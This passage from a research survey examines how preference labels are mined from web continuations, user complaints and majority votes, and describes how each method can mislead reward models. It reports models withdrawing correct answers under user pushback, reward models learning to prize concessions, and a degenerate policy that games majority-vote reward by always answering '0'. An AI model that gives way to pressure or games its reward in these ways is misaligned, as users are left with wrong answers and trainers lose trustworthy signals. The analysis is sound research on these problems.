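3. Put up to 32 pieces in a batch, and have the reward model score every continuation after every opening.
4. For each opening, compare the score of its own continuation with the score of each of the others, using the Bradley–Terry loss.
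5. Add a small penalty on the square of every score, to keep the scores near zero.

Write s(i, j) for the score of continuation j after opening i. The loss for opening i is then

L(i) = average over all j ≠ i of log(1 + e^(s(i, j) − s(i, i))) + 0.01 × [s(i, i)² + average over all j ≠ i of s(i, j)²]

The penalty stops the scores from drifting or growing very large, which the Bradley–Terry part alone would allow. This matters for best-of-N, where a single outlier can decide the choice. In a test on school mathematics problems, a reward model trained with the penalty picked better answers as N grew, until the gain levelled off. Without the penalty, accuracy peaked at a small N and eventually fell below that of a random pick.

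The training run used 11 million tokens, split into about 7,200 pieces with 31 comparisons each, or some 220,000 comparisons in total. Nobody labelled the comparisons, but the text had already been selected for quality, because the team used only the parts of two web collections that the AI company Hugging Face had released as higher quality. Training on one collection raised the score on the benchmark described below by 7.7 points, compared with 5.3 for the other.

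The chosen texts can still be odd. One page in the data contains a problem about finding the height of a room with a 24-by-48-foot floor and a 56-foot space diagonal. The answer, 16 feet, is followed by an invitation to report spelling mistakes and a list of other problems about cuboids. If the cut falls just after the answer, the chosen text is the invitation and the list. The team also joined the pages before cutting, so some "true" continuations must run into a different page.

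### What the reward models gained

In its main tests, the team started from Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, and used RewardBench 2, a benchmark covering mathematics, factual accuracy, safety and following instructions. The table shows the largest gain, in percentage points, over the same model before training.

| Setting | Mathematics | Safety | Other subjects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
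| Batches of 32, cuts anywhere | +16.1 | +5.4 | +7.4 | +7.7 |
| Batches of 8, cuts anywhere | +9.6 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| Cuts only between sentences | +4.6 | +1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |

Surprisingly, training on mathematical web pages improves a reward model's judgment of safety. But the figures somewhat overstate the gains, because each one is taken from the best point in a training run. In the bottom row, the overall gain is smaller than the gain in every part, which can only happen if the parts peaked at different times. The scores were also low to begin with, averaging about 26 per cent over five random starts, and the trained model reached 36.2. A reward model built on the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 57.0, fifth among models of its size.

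Fan and colleagues also used this larger reward model to train policies by reinforcement learning. Its scores raised a 3-billion-parameter policy from 26.8 to 42.0 per cent on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Two strong reward models trained on 26 million curated pairs brought the same policy to 41.9 and 43.9 per cent. But a control reward model with no training on web text and a random scoring layer still brought it to 39.9 per cent, so training on the continuations accounts for about 2 of the 15 points gained. In the other three comparisons, this training added between 0.7 and 1.1 points. It helped every time, but much of the improvement came from elsewhere.

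### Why the rejected text decides what is learned

Cutting text only between sentences, rather than anywhere, removed nearly all of the overall gain. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the rejected texts. When cuts can fall anywhere, neighbouring pieces of one page often land in the same batch. An opening's rejected texts then include passages by the same author on the same subject, and the reward model has to follow the argument to tell which one comes next. Cutting only between sentences discards many passages, and those that remain come from unrelated pages, so the model can reject the wrong ones on topic alone. But the comparison changed both where the cuts fell and which passages shared a batch, so it can't show how much each contributed.

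The log-ratio result from earlier makes the general point precise. Under the continuation rule, the chosen texts for an opening are what writers put after it, and the rejected texts are continuations in general. So the best score is

s(text, opening) = log [P(text | opening) / P(text)] + constant

which measures how much the opening raises the text's probability. Stock phrases score close to the constant because they turn up everywhere. And truth affects the score only where the opening makes a true continuation more likely.

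In an invented example, half the pages about the Great Wall of China are chatty lists of trivia and half are history lessons. After their openings, 90 per cent of the trivia pages and 10 per cent of the lessons go on to repeat the myth that the wall is visible from the Moon, and the rest correct it. The myth and the correction are therefore equally common overall. After a chatty opening, however, the myth is 1.8 times as common as it is overall, and the correction is only 0.2 times as common. The myth's score is therefore higher by log 9, or about 2.2, and the reward model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the myth being the better continuation. After an opening in the style of a lesson, the correction has that probability instead. If the opening doesn't indicate the kind of page, the two continuations score the same.

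A reward model with this preference favours answers that resemble the text usually found around similar questions. In the case of the wall, a casual question gets the factual error that casual pages repeat, while a question phrased like a historian's gets the correction. The hidden value is typicality, meaning that a text counts as good if it resembles what people already write in such a place. That suits a student who wants the standard method, but not a reader who wants an unusual proof or a minority view.

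In mathematics, the typical continuation is usually also the correct one. A solution that begins with a floor of 24 by 48 feet has to keep using those numbers, and most worked solutions on filtered pages are presumably right. Fan and colleagues think the method can be used on any subject, but they acknowledge that mathematical text may give a slightly clearer signal because each step follows closely from the one before. Their results are therefore weak evidence about what a model would learn if the same rule were applied to pages of medical advice or political comment.

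### Text that users wrote as the standard

A real continuation includes any links and spelling notices in the source text. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, avoid this by keeping the human text out of the pair and using it as a standard for judging responses. In their method, PUGC, a language model reads a text that somebody posted online, writes a question that the text could answer, and checks that the text contains enough information to answer it. The policy then writes several responses, and a reward model scores each one using the original text as the reference answer. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen text and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected text.

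Suppose a reviewer complains that the first half of a novel is slow. The model might turn the review into a question about whether the novel suits an impatient reader. A response that warns about the pace would then tend to score higher than one that calls the book gripping. PUGC is only partly a mining rule, because a model scores the responses, but it scores them against a text that its author never offered as a standard.

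With 60,000 texts, the method brought a 7-billion-parameter model to a length-corrected win rate of 35.9 per cent on AlpacaEval 2. The same training on prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, gave 26.6 per cent. The two runs differed in both questions and scoring, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the human texts. In a smaller test that does isolate it, using 202 pairs of responses, showing the reward model the original text raised its agreement with GPT-4-Turbo by about 8 points when ties counted as half, and by 6 when they didn't count.

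The method assumes that people post online to share what they know and to answer questions readers may have. Many do, but others write to complain, to sell something or to be admired, and people with no strong feelings mostly don't write at all. The check for sufficient information doesn't solve this problem, because a confident falsehood can fully answer a question. Tan and colleagues also use the term "user-generated" loosely, since their sources include computer code and a collection of instruction examples as well as Stack Exchange.

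They found that the quality of the texts made little difference, while more texts helped a great deal, possibly because the reward model can learn what a relevant answer should cover even from a poor text. In a separate test, GPT-4-Turbo judged answers about books to be better after training on book reviews from the website Goodreads than after training on general text. This doesn't settle whether readers should want a reviewer's idea of a good answer, since people who review novels for pleasure aren't typical of people who ask about them.

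### The premise behind later answers

The later-answer rule needs an assumption about what users achieve when they object. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, state it as a formula. Let R be one user's satisfaction with an answer to the original request. Then

E[R(answer after the message) − R(answer before it) | the message contains feedback] > 0

In words, a message that asks for a change makes the next answer more satisfying on average. They list several ways in which a single case can go wrong:

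- The model misunderstands the message, or its revision fails.
- The message moves on to the next step of the task and doesn't ask for a revision.
- The user's goals change, or the message adds a new requirement.
- The user wants different things in different tasks, or contradicts an earlier wish.

They also warn that satisfaction isn't truth or safety, because users may like unwarranted confidence, flattery or unsafe content.

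The premise concerns the average change, but a mining rule labels every pair. Suppose 30 per cent of revisions raise satisfaction by 3 points and 70 per cent lower it by 1. The average change is +0.2, so the premise holds, yet a rule that always labels the later answer as better mislabels 70 per cent of the pairs.

UPSHIFT records a model's internal activity during the first answer and during a later one, averages the difference over one user's conversations, and adds that average to the model's activity when it answers the same user's next question. It doesn't form pairs. The team tested it on 40 simulated users, each a language model with a profile based on a real person's LinkedIn page. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the best setting raised the Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses, from 1364 to 1605. But a user's own average beat another user's by only 32 to 72 points, so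 much of the improvement seems to come from something common to later answers, regardless of the user. Because the users were simulated, the experiment can't show whether real people's objections satisfy the premise.

### Building pairs from complaints

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sort users' objections into four kinds: the user rephrases the request, points out an error and says how to fix it, points out an error without saying how to fix it, or asks for clarification. Praise is a fifth category. One of the researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public archive of chats with 25 models, and found 101 cases of feedback, only 9 of them praise. They note that when a user rephrases a request, the old and new answers can form a preference pair, "assuming that the following model's response would be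 better".

A language model then searched the whole archive and returned about 174,000 cases, roughly 15 negative for each positive. On the conversations that the team had labelled by hand, 58 of the 134 cases it reported were right. Many of the others were new requests that it had misclassified as complaints, and a later-answer rule would turn these into pairs of answers to two different questions.

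Training on the answers that users had praised still helped. GPT-4 preferred the trained 7-billion-parameter model to the untrained one in 78 per cent of cases. But training on the same number of random answers from the archive gave 75 per cent, so most of the benefit came from training on chats at all. Adding complaints as negative examples brought the figure to 79 per cent.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats a user's complaint as evidence that an answer was bad, but doesn't assume that the next answer was better. It starts from about 149,000 conversations in WildChat, an archive of ordinary ChatGPT use. GPT-4 searched these for signs of dissatisfaction and summarised what the user wanted, such as short and direct answers. The rejected text was the answer that drew the complaint, and the chosen text was a new answer that GPT-4 wrote with the summary as its instructions.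 This produced 20,281 pairs.

This removes cases in which the original chatbot failed to fix the problem, but it introduces a confound. GPT-4 wrote all the chosen texts, while the rejected ones came from the older models in the archive, so a reward model could learn to recognise GPT-4's style. Shi and colleagues also built versions in which the policy itself wrote both texts, one with the summary and one without. Those pairs avoid the confound, but smaller models often failed to use the summary, and only about half of their chosen texts matched the user's wishes better than the rejected ones. The team discarded the other pairs.

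The paper's own check shows how much the label depends on the summary. When GPT-4 compared the two texts in a pair without seeing what the user had asked for, it often preferred the plain answer. It tended to agree with the label only when given the user's wishes as a checklist. Training on the pairs still improved results on general benchmarks. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, rose from 24.3 to 34.9 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, for instance, compared with 32.5 per cent when trained on pairs based on UltraFeedback.

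### The dispute over noise

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested the later-answer rule almost directly. They took LMSYS conversations in which the user complained, and used a reward model to compare the chatbot's answers before and after the complaint. The later answer won 58 per cent of the time when the reward model was given both the original request and the complaint, and 25 per cent when it was given only the request. On WildChat, where the chatbots were stronger, the later answer won 74 per cent of the time when the complaint was included.

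The drop from 58 to 25 matters to developers who pair the earlier and later answers under the opening request alone. The later answer may contain only the corrected line of code, or it may be a version for children that the user didn't ask for at first. It makes sense as a reply to the complaint but looks worse as a reply to the opening request. Pairing the answers this way trains a reward model on preferences whose reason is missing from the prompt.

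Liu and colleagues then had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers with or without the complaint. The answers written with the complaint beat those written from the request alone in only 48 per cent of comparisons when the reward model was given the complaint, and in 19 per cent when it wasn't. The team also trained two 7-billion-parameter models on each kind of answer, using complaints from each archive, for four comparisons in all. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, training on the answers written with the complaint gave better results in three of the four. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it gave worse results in all four, and in one case the score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. The team suggests that a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

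Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is good and the measurement is flawed. They planted errors in 2,000 strong answers, for instance by swapping cause and effect or leaving out a condition that stops a database command from deleting every account. A model then revised each answer, either with a message saying what was wrong or without one. They repeated the comparison on 1,000 real complaints.

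| | Liu and colleagues | Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer that uses the complaint | Rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | Revised by a large or a small model |
| What it competes with | A fresh answer to the request alone | A revision of the same answer without the complaint |
| Measure | A reward model's overall preference | Whether the revision fixed the problem in the complaint |
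| Main result | Won 48 per cent, or 19 per cent with the complaint hidden | On real complaints, fixed 89 against 70 per cent (large model) and 53 against 26 per cent (small model) |

With planted errors, the message raised the share of fixes from 86 to 96 per cent for the large model and from 49 to 81 per cent for the small one, though one passage in the paper gives 43 and 78 for the small model. A message indicating only that something was wrong still raised the share, by 3 and 10 points respectively.

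The team then took cases where the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and the one made without it had not, and asked a strong language model which was better overall. On real complaints, it picked the fixed answer in 34 per cent of the large model's cases and 54 per cent of the small model's. They conclude that models acting as judges miss the same errors that models can't find without help, and are influenced by style instead. If they are right, the poor win rates in Liu and colleagues' experiments are partly due to a reward model that couldn't detect the improvement.

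The experiment with planted errors is convincing, because the complaint is true by construction and a fix is a real improvement. The experiment with real complaints shows less, because a revision written in response to a complaint will do more of what the user asked for, whether or not the user was right. The automatic test of whether a problem was fixed also agreed only weakly with a human annotator on real cases (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), against 0.81 on planted ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that the test is only an approximation on real data.

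The two studies therefore disagree less about the feedback than about what counts as better. Liu and colleagues measured general quality with a reward model, while the reply measured compliance with the complaint. A developer who mines conversations has to choose between the two, and one who uses the later-answer rule implicitly chooses compliance.

### A correct answer withdrawn

Suppose, for example, that a user asks whether a £100 coat is back at its old price after a shop raises the price by 20 per cent and later cuts it by 20 per cent. The assistant says no, because the price rises to £120 and the 20 per cent cut then takes off £24, leaving £96. The user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistant apologises, says that equal percentages cancel out, and changes its answer to £100. The user thanks the assistant.

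The later-answer rule chooses £100 and rejects £96, although £96 is correct. The evidence for this choice looks unusually good by the usual categories. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' 2024 instructions to their search model list "Are you sure?" among the negative kinds of feedback, and "Thank you" counts as praise for the answer before it. WildFeedback's method might produce a preferred answer with the right arithmetic, if GPT-4 kept to £96 when it wrote the new answer, but the original correct answer would still be rejected.

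This conversation fits the premise in UPSHIFT because the user's satisfaction did go up, but the premise doesn't cover whether the coat costs £96.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured how often such reversals happen. Small open models answered multiple-choice questions, met the same challenge that the user makes above, and then wrote a reply before answering again. If a is the share of first answers that are right, k the share of right answers that the model abandons, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects, accuracy changes by

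(1 − a)c − ak

The challenge therefore helps only if a is below c/(c + k). We can also use Lee's rates to calculate how often the later-answer rule would choose the wrong answer. MMLU and ARC-Challenge are two sets of exam-style questions.

| Model, questions and limit on the reply | Right to wrong, per 1,000 questions | Wrong to right, per 1,000 questions | Share of these changes where the rule prefers the wrong answer |
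|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU, 96 tokens | 55 | 42 | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU, 1,024 tokens | 90 | 147 | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge, 1,024 tokens | 31 | 70 | 31% |
| OLMo-2-7B, ARC-Challenge, 1,024 tokens | 98 | 86 | 53% |

With room to reason, Qwen3-4B changed wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse, but taking the later answer as better would still put about a third of the pairs in which correctness changed in the wrong order. Other models do worse. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* reports that two models in a 2026 experiment abandoned 42 and 43 per cent of their right answers under pressure and corrected only about 13 per cent of their wrong ones. By Lee's formula, pushback would help those models only if fewer than a quarter of their first answers were right.

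In most of Lee's conversations, the correctness of the answer didn't change, and these conversations may do more harm than the reversals. OLMo-2-7B opened about 80 per cent of its replies on MMLU with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", often before repeating the same correct answer. A first answer almost never begins that way, because there is nothing to concede. If 80 per cent of the chosen texts contain a concession and one in a thousand rejected texts does, the log-ratio formula gives the concession a weight of log 800, or 6.7. The exact weight would differ because these pairs aren't independent draws. A reward model trained on them would learn to score replies higher for conceding, whatever followed the concession.

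Larger models also give way to pressure from users. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did so in 18 per cent of trials when users asserted something false. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that under pressure, reasoning models often give a wrong answer even though their written reasoning stays correct. An archive that keeps only the final answers would lose the evidence that the model had reasoned correctly.

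The later-answer rule may also make successive models more likely to give way to users. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Models with only ordinary language training mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. Every version with further training dropped its answers more often. Archived conversations come from these further-trained models, so the rule would mark their habit of giving way as an improvement, and the next model could learn it more strongly.

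Giving way isn't always a fault. If a user says that a wedding toast sounds too stiff, the assistant should change it, because the user is the authority on that. Advice falls in between. When an assistant suggests keeping a job until a new one is certain and the user objects, some people would want it to defend the advice and others would want help handing in their notice. Treating the later answer as better always favours the second group.

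### The users who push back

Only about 13 per cent of the WildChat conversations that Shi and colleagues searched contained a clear sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, and dissatisfaction was much more common. Satisfied users mostly leave without saying so. Suppose 100 users get a long answer. 80 are happy with it and say nothing, 15 ask for a shorter one, and 5 ask for more detail. The archive then yields 20 pairs, and 15 of them mark the shorter answer as better, even though 80 of the 100 users liked the long one.

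Users who do respond have particular tastes. Many people use LMSYS to test models, and Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praised answers there were lower in quality than average. Many of these requests tried to get the model to do something harmful, and users praised it as encouragement when it complied. Under 3 per cent of answers were outright refusals, so there are probably few pairs in which a user pressed the model until it stopped refusing. Shi and colleagues still told GPT-4 to make its rewritten answers safe, but admit that this isn't foolproof.

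Even a reasonable objection may apply to only one person. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They had a model judge whether the correction in each real complaint would suit everyone who asked the same question, and it judged that only 47.9 per cent would. A developer who pools the remaining complaints with the others trains the reward model to favour vegan pasta for everyone. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues avoid this by using each user's corrections only for that user. The drawback is that a user who likes being agreed with will get more agreement.

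## When the answer a model gives most often is taken as better

The rules so far all start from something a person did, even if only writing the next paragraph. The self-agreement rule requires no human involvement because it only counts a model's own answers.

Developers first used such counts to get better answers from a trained model, in a technique called self-consistency. The model writes several solutions to a problem, with some randomness so that they differ, and returns the most common final answer. Two solutions count as agreeing if they reach the same answer, even by different reasoning.

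### From counts to preference pairs

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, turned the count into training data:

1. The model attempts each problem eight times.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt and counts how many attempts share it.
3. If the most common answer has at least half the votes, one of the responses that gave it becomes the chosen text, and a response with the rarest answer becomes the rejected one. Otherwise the problem is dropped.
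4. The model trains directly on these pairs, and each pair counts in proportion to its margin, (votes for the chosen answer − votes for the rejected answer) / attempts.
5. The trained model repeats the process, with extra problems that a model has written.

Suppose a model attempts a sum eight times, and five attempts end in 18, two in 24 and one in 20. One of the five responses ending in 18 becomes the chosen text, the response ending in 20 becomes the rejected one, and the pair has a weight of (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5.

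On maths problems, training a model to prefer its most frequent answer worked nearly as well as training it on the true answers. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, two rounds of this training raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 41.2 to 63.9 per cent. Pairs built from the true answers raised it to 64.3 per cent, and pairs ranked by an existing reward model only to 50.1. On the harder MATH problems, accuracy rose from 14.5 to 19.7 per cent, against 20.3 with true answers.

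When Prasad and colleagues raised the threshold in step 3 from a tenth of the votes to seven tenths on MATH, the chosen answers became much more reliable, but the number of pairs fell from 6,700 to about 700. The trained model did best with the threshold at half. At that setting, only about 600 of the 6,700 original training problems passed in the first round, so the model learned mostly from problems on which its answers already mostly agreed.

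The model's answers also became more consistent with each other after each round. This made rejected texts hard to find, so the team had to sample eight more attempts with more randomness to get some different answers.

### Rewarding the majority directly

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the count as a reward for reinforcement learning instead of forming pairs. The model attempts each question 64 times. A response gets 1 if its answer matches the most common one and 0 if it doesn't, and 32 of the responses go into training. The model trains on the test questions themselves, without the answers. The table gives accuracy before and after training, in per cent. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a selection from MATH, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

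| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains in mathematics are large, but those on GPQA are small, and one model got worse. One likely reason is that GPQA questions have only three wrong options, written to be tempting, so a model's mistakes are more likely to fall on the same wrong answer.

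The method works on AIME, which is surprising because the most common answer was right only 37 per cent of the time at the start. Zuo and colleagues explain this by what they call a "lucky hit", where a response gets the correct reward even though the vote picked a wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer is 12, two of ten attempts give 15, and the other eight give eight different wrong answers. The vote picks 15, but the other eight attempts still correctly get a reward of 0. By this measure, 92 per cent of the rewards on AIME were correct at the start.

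Although eight of the ten rewards were right, the strongest push is towards a wrong answer. In the variant of reinforcement learning described earlier, which rescales the rewards within each group, the two responses with the answer 15 get +2 each and the other eight get −0.5 each. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same failure, in which a popular wrong answer is rewarded and its share of the votes grows from round to round. It proposes checking answers with a tool, which means the choice no longer rests on agreement alone.

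### When a vote helps

In the simplest case, with two possible answers and independent attempts, a majority vote makes the more probable answer even more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is right. If each attempt is right with probability 0.6, a majority of 9 attempts is right 73 per cent of the time, a majority of 25 is right 85 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. If each attempt is right with probability 0.4, the same votes are right 27, 15 and 2 per cent of the time.

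When there are many possible answers, the right one can win with much less than half the votes. Suppose a model is right 30 per cent of the time and never makes the same mistake twice. In nine attempts, the right answer needs to turn up only twice to win, which happens about 80 per cent of the time. But if 40 per cent of the attempts share one mistake, such as forgetting to convert minutes to hours, that mistake will usually win, and more attempts make this more likely. The linking assumption is therefore that no single mistake is more common than the right answer, which can be true even if the model is usually wrong.

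Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two ways in which a vote can go wrong. Let B be 1 if the answer the model would give most often over unlimited attempts is wrong, and 0 if it is right. Let V be the chance that a limited sample has a different majority from unlimited attempts. With two possible answers, the chance that the vote is wrong is

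U = B + (1 − 2B)V

For nine votes in the example above, V is 0.27. If the leading answer is right, U is also 0.27, and more votes bring it towards 0. If the leading answer is wrong, U is 1 − 0.27 = 0.73, and more votes bring it towards 1.

The team trained models on majority-vote pairs, with more cautious updates where the vote was close. This method matched or beat the best rival in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it deals only with V. The team acknowledges that B generally can't be detected without outside information, because a decisive wrong majority looks like a decisive right one.

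### The proof that the leading answer takes over

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) states as a proposition that if training gives a reward of 1 for the majority answer and 0 for any other, the probability of the answer that was most likely at the start converges to 1, whether or not that answer is true.

Suppose a model has two possible answers and gives the leading one with probability p. If there are so many votes that this answer always wins, the expected reward is p. Training adjusts the answer's log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], and a small increase in the log-odds raises the expected reward by p(1 − p) times that increase. This factor is 0.24 at p = 0.6 and stays positive until p reaches 1, so training keeps raising p. With only a few votes at each step, the other answer can win by chance, and the same process then drives that answer's probability to 1.

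A penalty for drifting from the original model keeps p below 1. If the penalty's coefficient is λ, the odds of the leading answer grow by a factor of e^(1/λ), so with λ = 0.5 an answer that starts at 60 per cent ends at about 92 per cent. But both Prasad and colleagues and Wang, Wang and colleagues measure drift from the latest version of the model, which changes each round, so the penalty doesn't hold the model near its starting point.

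The proposition also treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so training on one question can correct the majority answer to another. This seems to have happened in experiments by Zuo and colleagues, where one model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points above the accuracy of its majority answers before training. The model gained 45 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels but only 17 on the hardest, where it knew less.

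Zhang and colleagues saw majority-vote training collapse in one of their runs, but in their main results it did about as well as training on true answers (67.8 against 67.4 per cent on MATH-500, for a 3-billion-parameter model), so the collapse needn't come early. They also describe the extreme case of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem and gets the full reward because its answers always agree.

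### Two studies of voting that does harm

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) and *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often voting makes a model's answer worse. Both studied voting when a model answers rather than when it trains, but a mining rule would use the same votes as its labels.

| | Bahuguna | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, each at two levels of numerical precision |
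| Questions | All 198 in GPQA Diamond | 200 each from GSM8K and MATH-500 |
| Votes | 64 | 5 |
| Compared with | A single random attempt | The answer the model gives without randomness |
| Harm | The chance of a right answer fell on 56.6 per cent (Qwen) and 65.7 per cent (Llama) of questions | A right answer became wrong on 3 to 10.5 per cent of questions |
| Average accuracy | Rose by 2.7 and 4.0 points | Rose by 1.5 to 7 points in seven of eight tests, fell by 3 in the other |

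The harm rates aren't comparable, because Bahuguna counts a question as harmed if voting lowers its chance of a right answer by any amount. For example, a question counts as harmed if the model gets it right one time in ten without voting and never with it. Most questions can therefore get worse while the average improves, because many lose a little and a few gain a lot, in one case 70 points. Llama was also barely better than guessing before voting, so Qwen's result is the stronger evidence.

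With 64 votes, Qwen's most common answer was correct on 36.9 per cent of the questions. This figure matters more for mining, because a rule without a threshold would use a wrong answer as the chosen text on the other 63 per cent.

Requiring a minimum share of votes for the winning answer would probably have helped in the study by Yang and colleagues, because in 80 to 90 per cent of the cases of harm that answer had at most two of the five votes. Prasad and colleagues' threshold of half would have excluded these cases. A threshold would not have helped Bahuguna's models much. On questions where at least three quarters of the attempts agreed, Qwen's majority answer was right 52.5 per cent of the time and Llama's 28.6 per cent, which is slightly worse than Llama did when its attempts were divided. Prasad and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.8) between agreement and accuracy, but on mathematics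 and logic puzzles.

These are small models. Stronger ones make fewer mistakes, but they can still make the same mistake repeatedly. Bahuguna cites a 2026 study in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 got about nine in ten financial questions right. They repeated 60 per cent of their errors fairly consistently when the question was reworded. The two models also shared such errors 3.5 times as often as they would have by chance, so even a vote between models from different companies would have missed some of them.

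### Questions without an agreed answer

Suppose a developer applies the rule to a moral question, such as whether a nurse should join a strike that will delay operations, and the model says yes in 60 per cent of its attempts and no in the rest. The linking assumption does not apply here, because neither answer is a mistake that would vary from one attempt to the next, but the rule still produces pairs that mark yes as better.

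The threshold doesn't prevent this. When there are only two possible answers, one of them always has at least half the votes, so a threshold of half, which removes most hard mathematics problems, removes no yes-or-no questions. The weights help a little, because a five-to-three split gets a weight of only 0.25 and an even split gets 0. But if pairs favouring "no" count as negative, the average weight is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in favour of "yes". Training therefore pushes the model towards "yes", and the push grows as the share of "yes" rises. By the argument in the proof, a model that was divided between the two answers becomes certain of one.

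This is a prediction, because the training experiments above used mathematics, logic, science and general-knowledge questions, and none tested how majority voting affects a model's moral or political answers. It is unknown how far or how fast a real model's answers would change.

If the prediction is right, the rule favours the majority view in the text that the model learned from. A 60/40 split in the model's answers also depends on later training and on how the question is worded, so it can't be read as an opinion poll. But a model trained on many more defences of strikes than criticisms will probably defend strikes more often, and the rule then labels the defence as better. That label is a value judgment, because people who hold the minority view could know everything the majority knows and still reject it. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026)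 objects to majority voting even in mathematics, because a vote discards everything except the winning answer. On a contested question, the discarded information includes the extent of disagreement.

The rule also favours decisive answers. This has some merit, because a model that tells six nurses to strike and four not to is giving advice at random, and each of them might reasonably want the answer the others got. But a model could also be consistent by giving all ten the same account of both sides. Such an account can't win if the program that extracts the answers counts only "yes" or "no". Bahuguna, for example, drops responses without a readable answer before the vote, which is sensible for multiple-choice science but would exclude any response that says the question has no single answer.

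The reward that Zhang and colleagues propose instead of voting may favour decisiveness even more. At each step of a response, they measure which candidate answer the model gives the highest probability. They reward responses in which that answer matches the final one from early on and doesn't keep changing. On MMLU, the two matched at an average of 82 per cent of the steps in correct responses, against 24 per cent in incorrect ones, so the measure is useful for exam questions. But an essay on the nurses' strike that makes the best case for the other side before reaching its conclusion would presumably receive a lower reward, because the most likely answer would change along the way.

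Finally, the rule suits tasks with short answers, where repeated answers are easy to count. Prasad and colleagues tested it on logic puzzles that have a whole table as the answer, and two attempts rarely produced the same table. They had to double the number of attempts and, in the first round, accept any table that occurred twice. They leave for later work tasks such as summarising, which have no single answer to extract.

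When answers to a moral question vary in length and qualification, the way a program compares them can change which side wins. Suppose four of ten attempts say "no", two say "yes, if emergency care continues", two say "yes, if talks have failed" and two say "yes, if patients get notice". A program that reads only the first word counts six votes for "yes", so "yes" wins. A program that compares whole answers counts four votes for "no" and two for each version of "yes", so "no" wins. The model's attempts are the same in both cases, so the developer who wrote the program has decided the winner, probably without meaning to.

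### Searching for labels that fit together

A broader method looks for agreement between answers to different questions. Its best-known version is by Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. The items to label might be claims, which are true or false, or pairs of responses, in which one is better. The method looks for a set of labels in which each label is predictable from the others and no labels contradict one another. For instance, if A is labelled better than B, then B can't be labelled better than A.

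The large-scale version works like this:

1. The model labels every item, and a program resolves contradictions in favour of the most probable labels.
2. The program divides the items into groups, keeping items that could contradict each other together.
3. For each group, a copy of the model trains on the labels of all the other groups and then labels this one afresh. The program again resolves contradictions.
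4. The model trains on the new labels, and the process repeats from step 2.

This method is closer to asking a model for its verdict than counting answers is. But it keeps labels because they fit with the rest, and nobody has written down criteria for them.

Models trained on labels found this way did about as well on mathematics and truthfulness as models trained on true labels. For comparisons of how helpful a response is, these labels worked better than labels from crowd workers, and the team then trained a chat assistant with a reward model that had learned from no human labels. Language models already seem to distinguish between responses by helpfulness, as most people understand it.

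The method fails when the developer wants a distinction that isn't salient to the model. Wen and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers poems about the sun. The search can't discover that preference because nothing in the poems or the model indicates it. The same limit applies to more ordinary preferences, since labels that rank responses by length or formality can be just as predictable from one another as labels that rank them by helpfulness. If a hospital wants plain language but the model most strongly associates "better" with "more scholarly", the search will return a coherent ranking by scholarliness.

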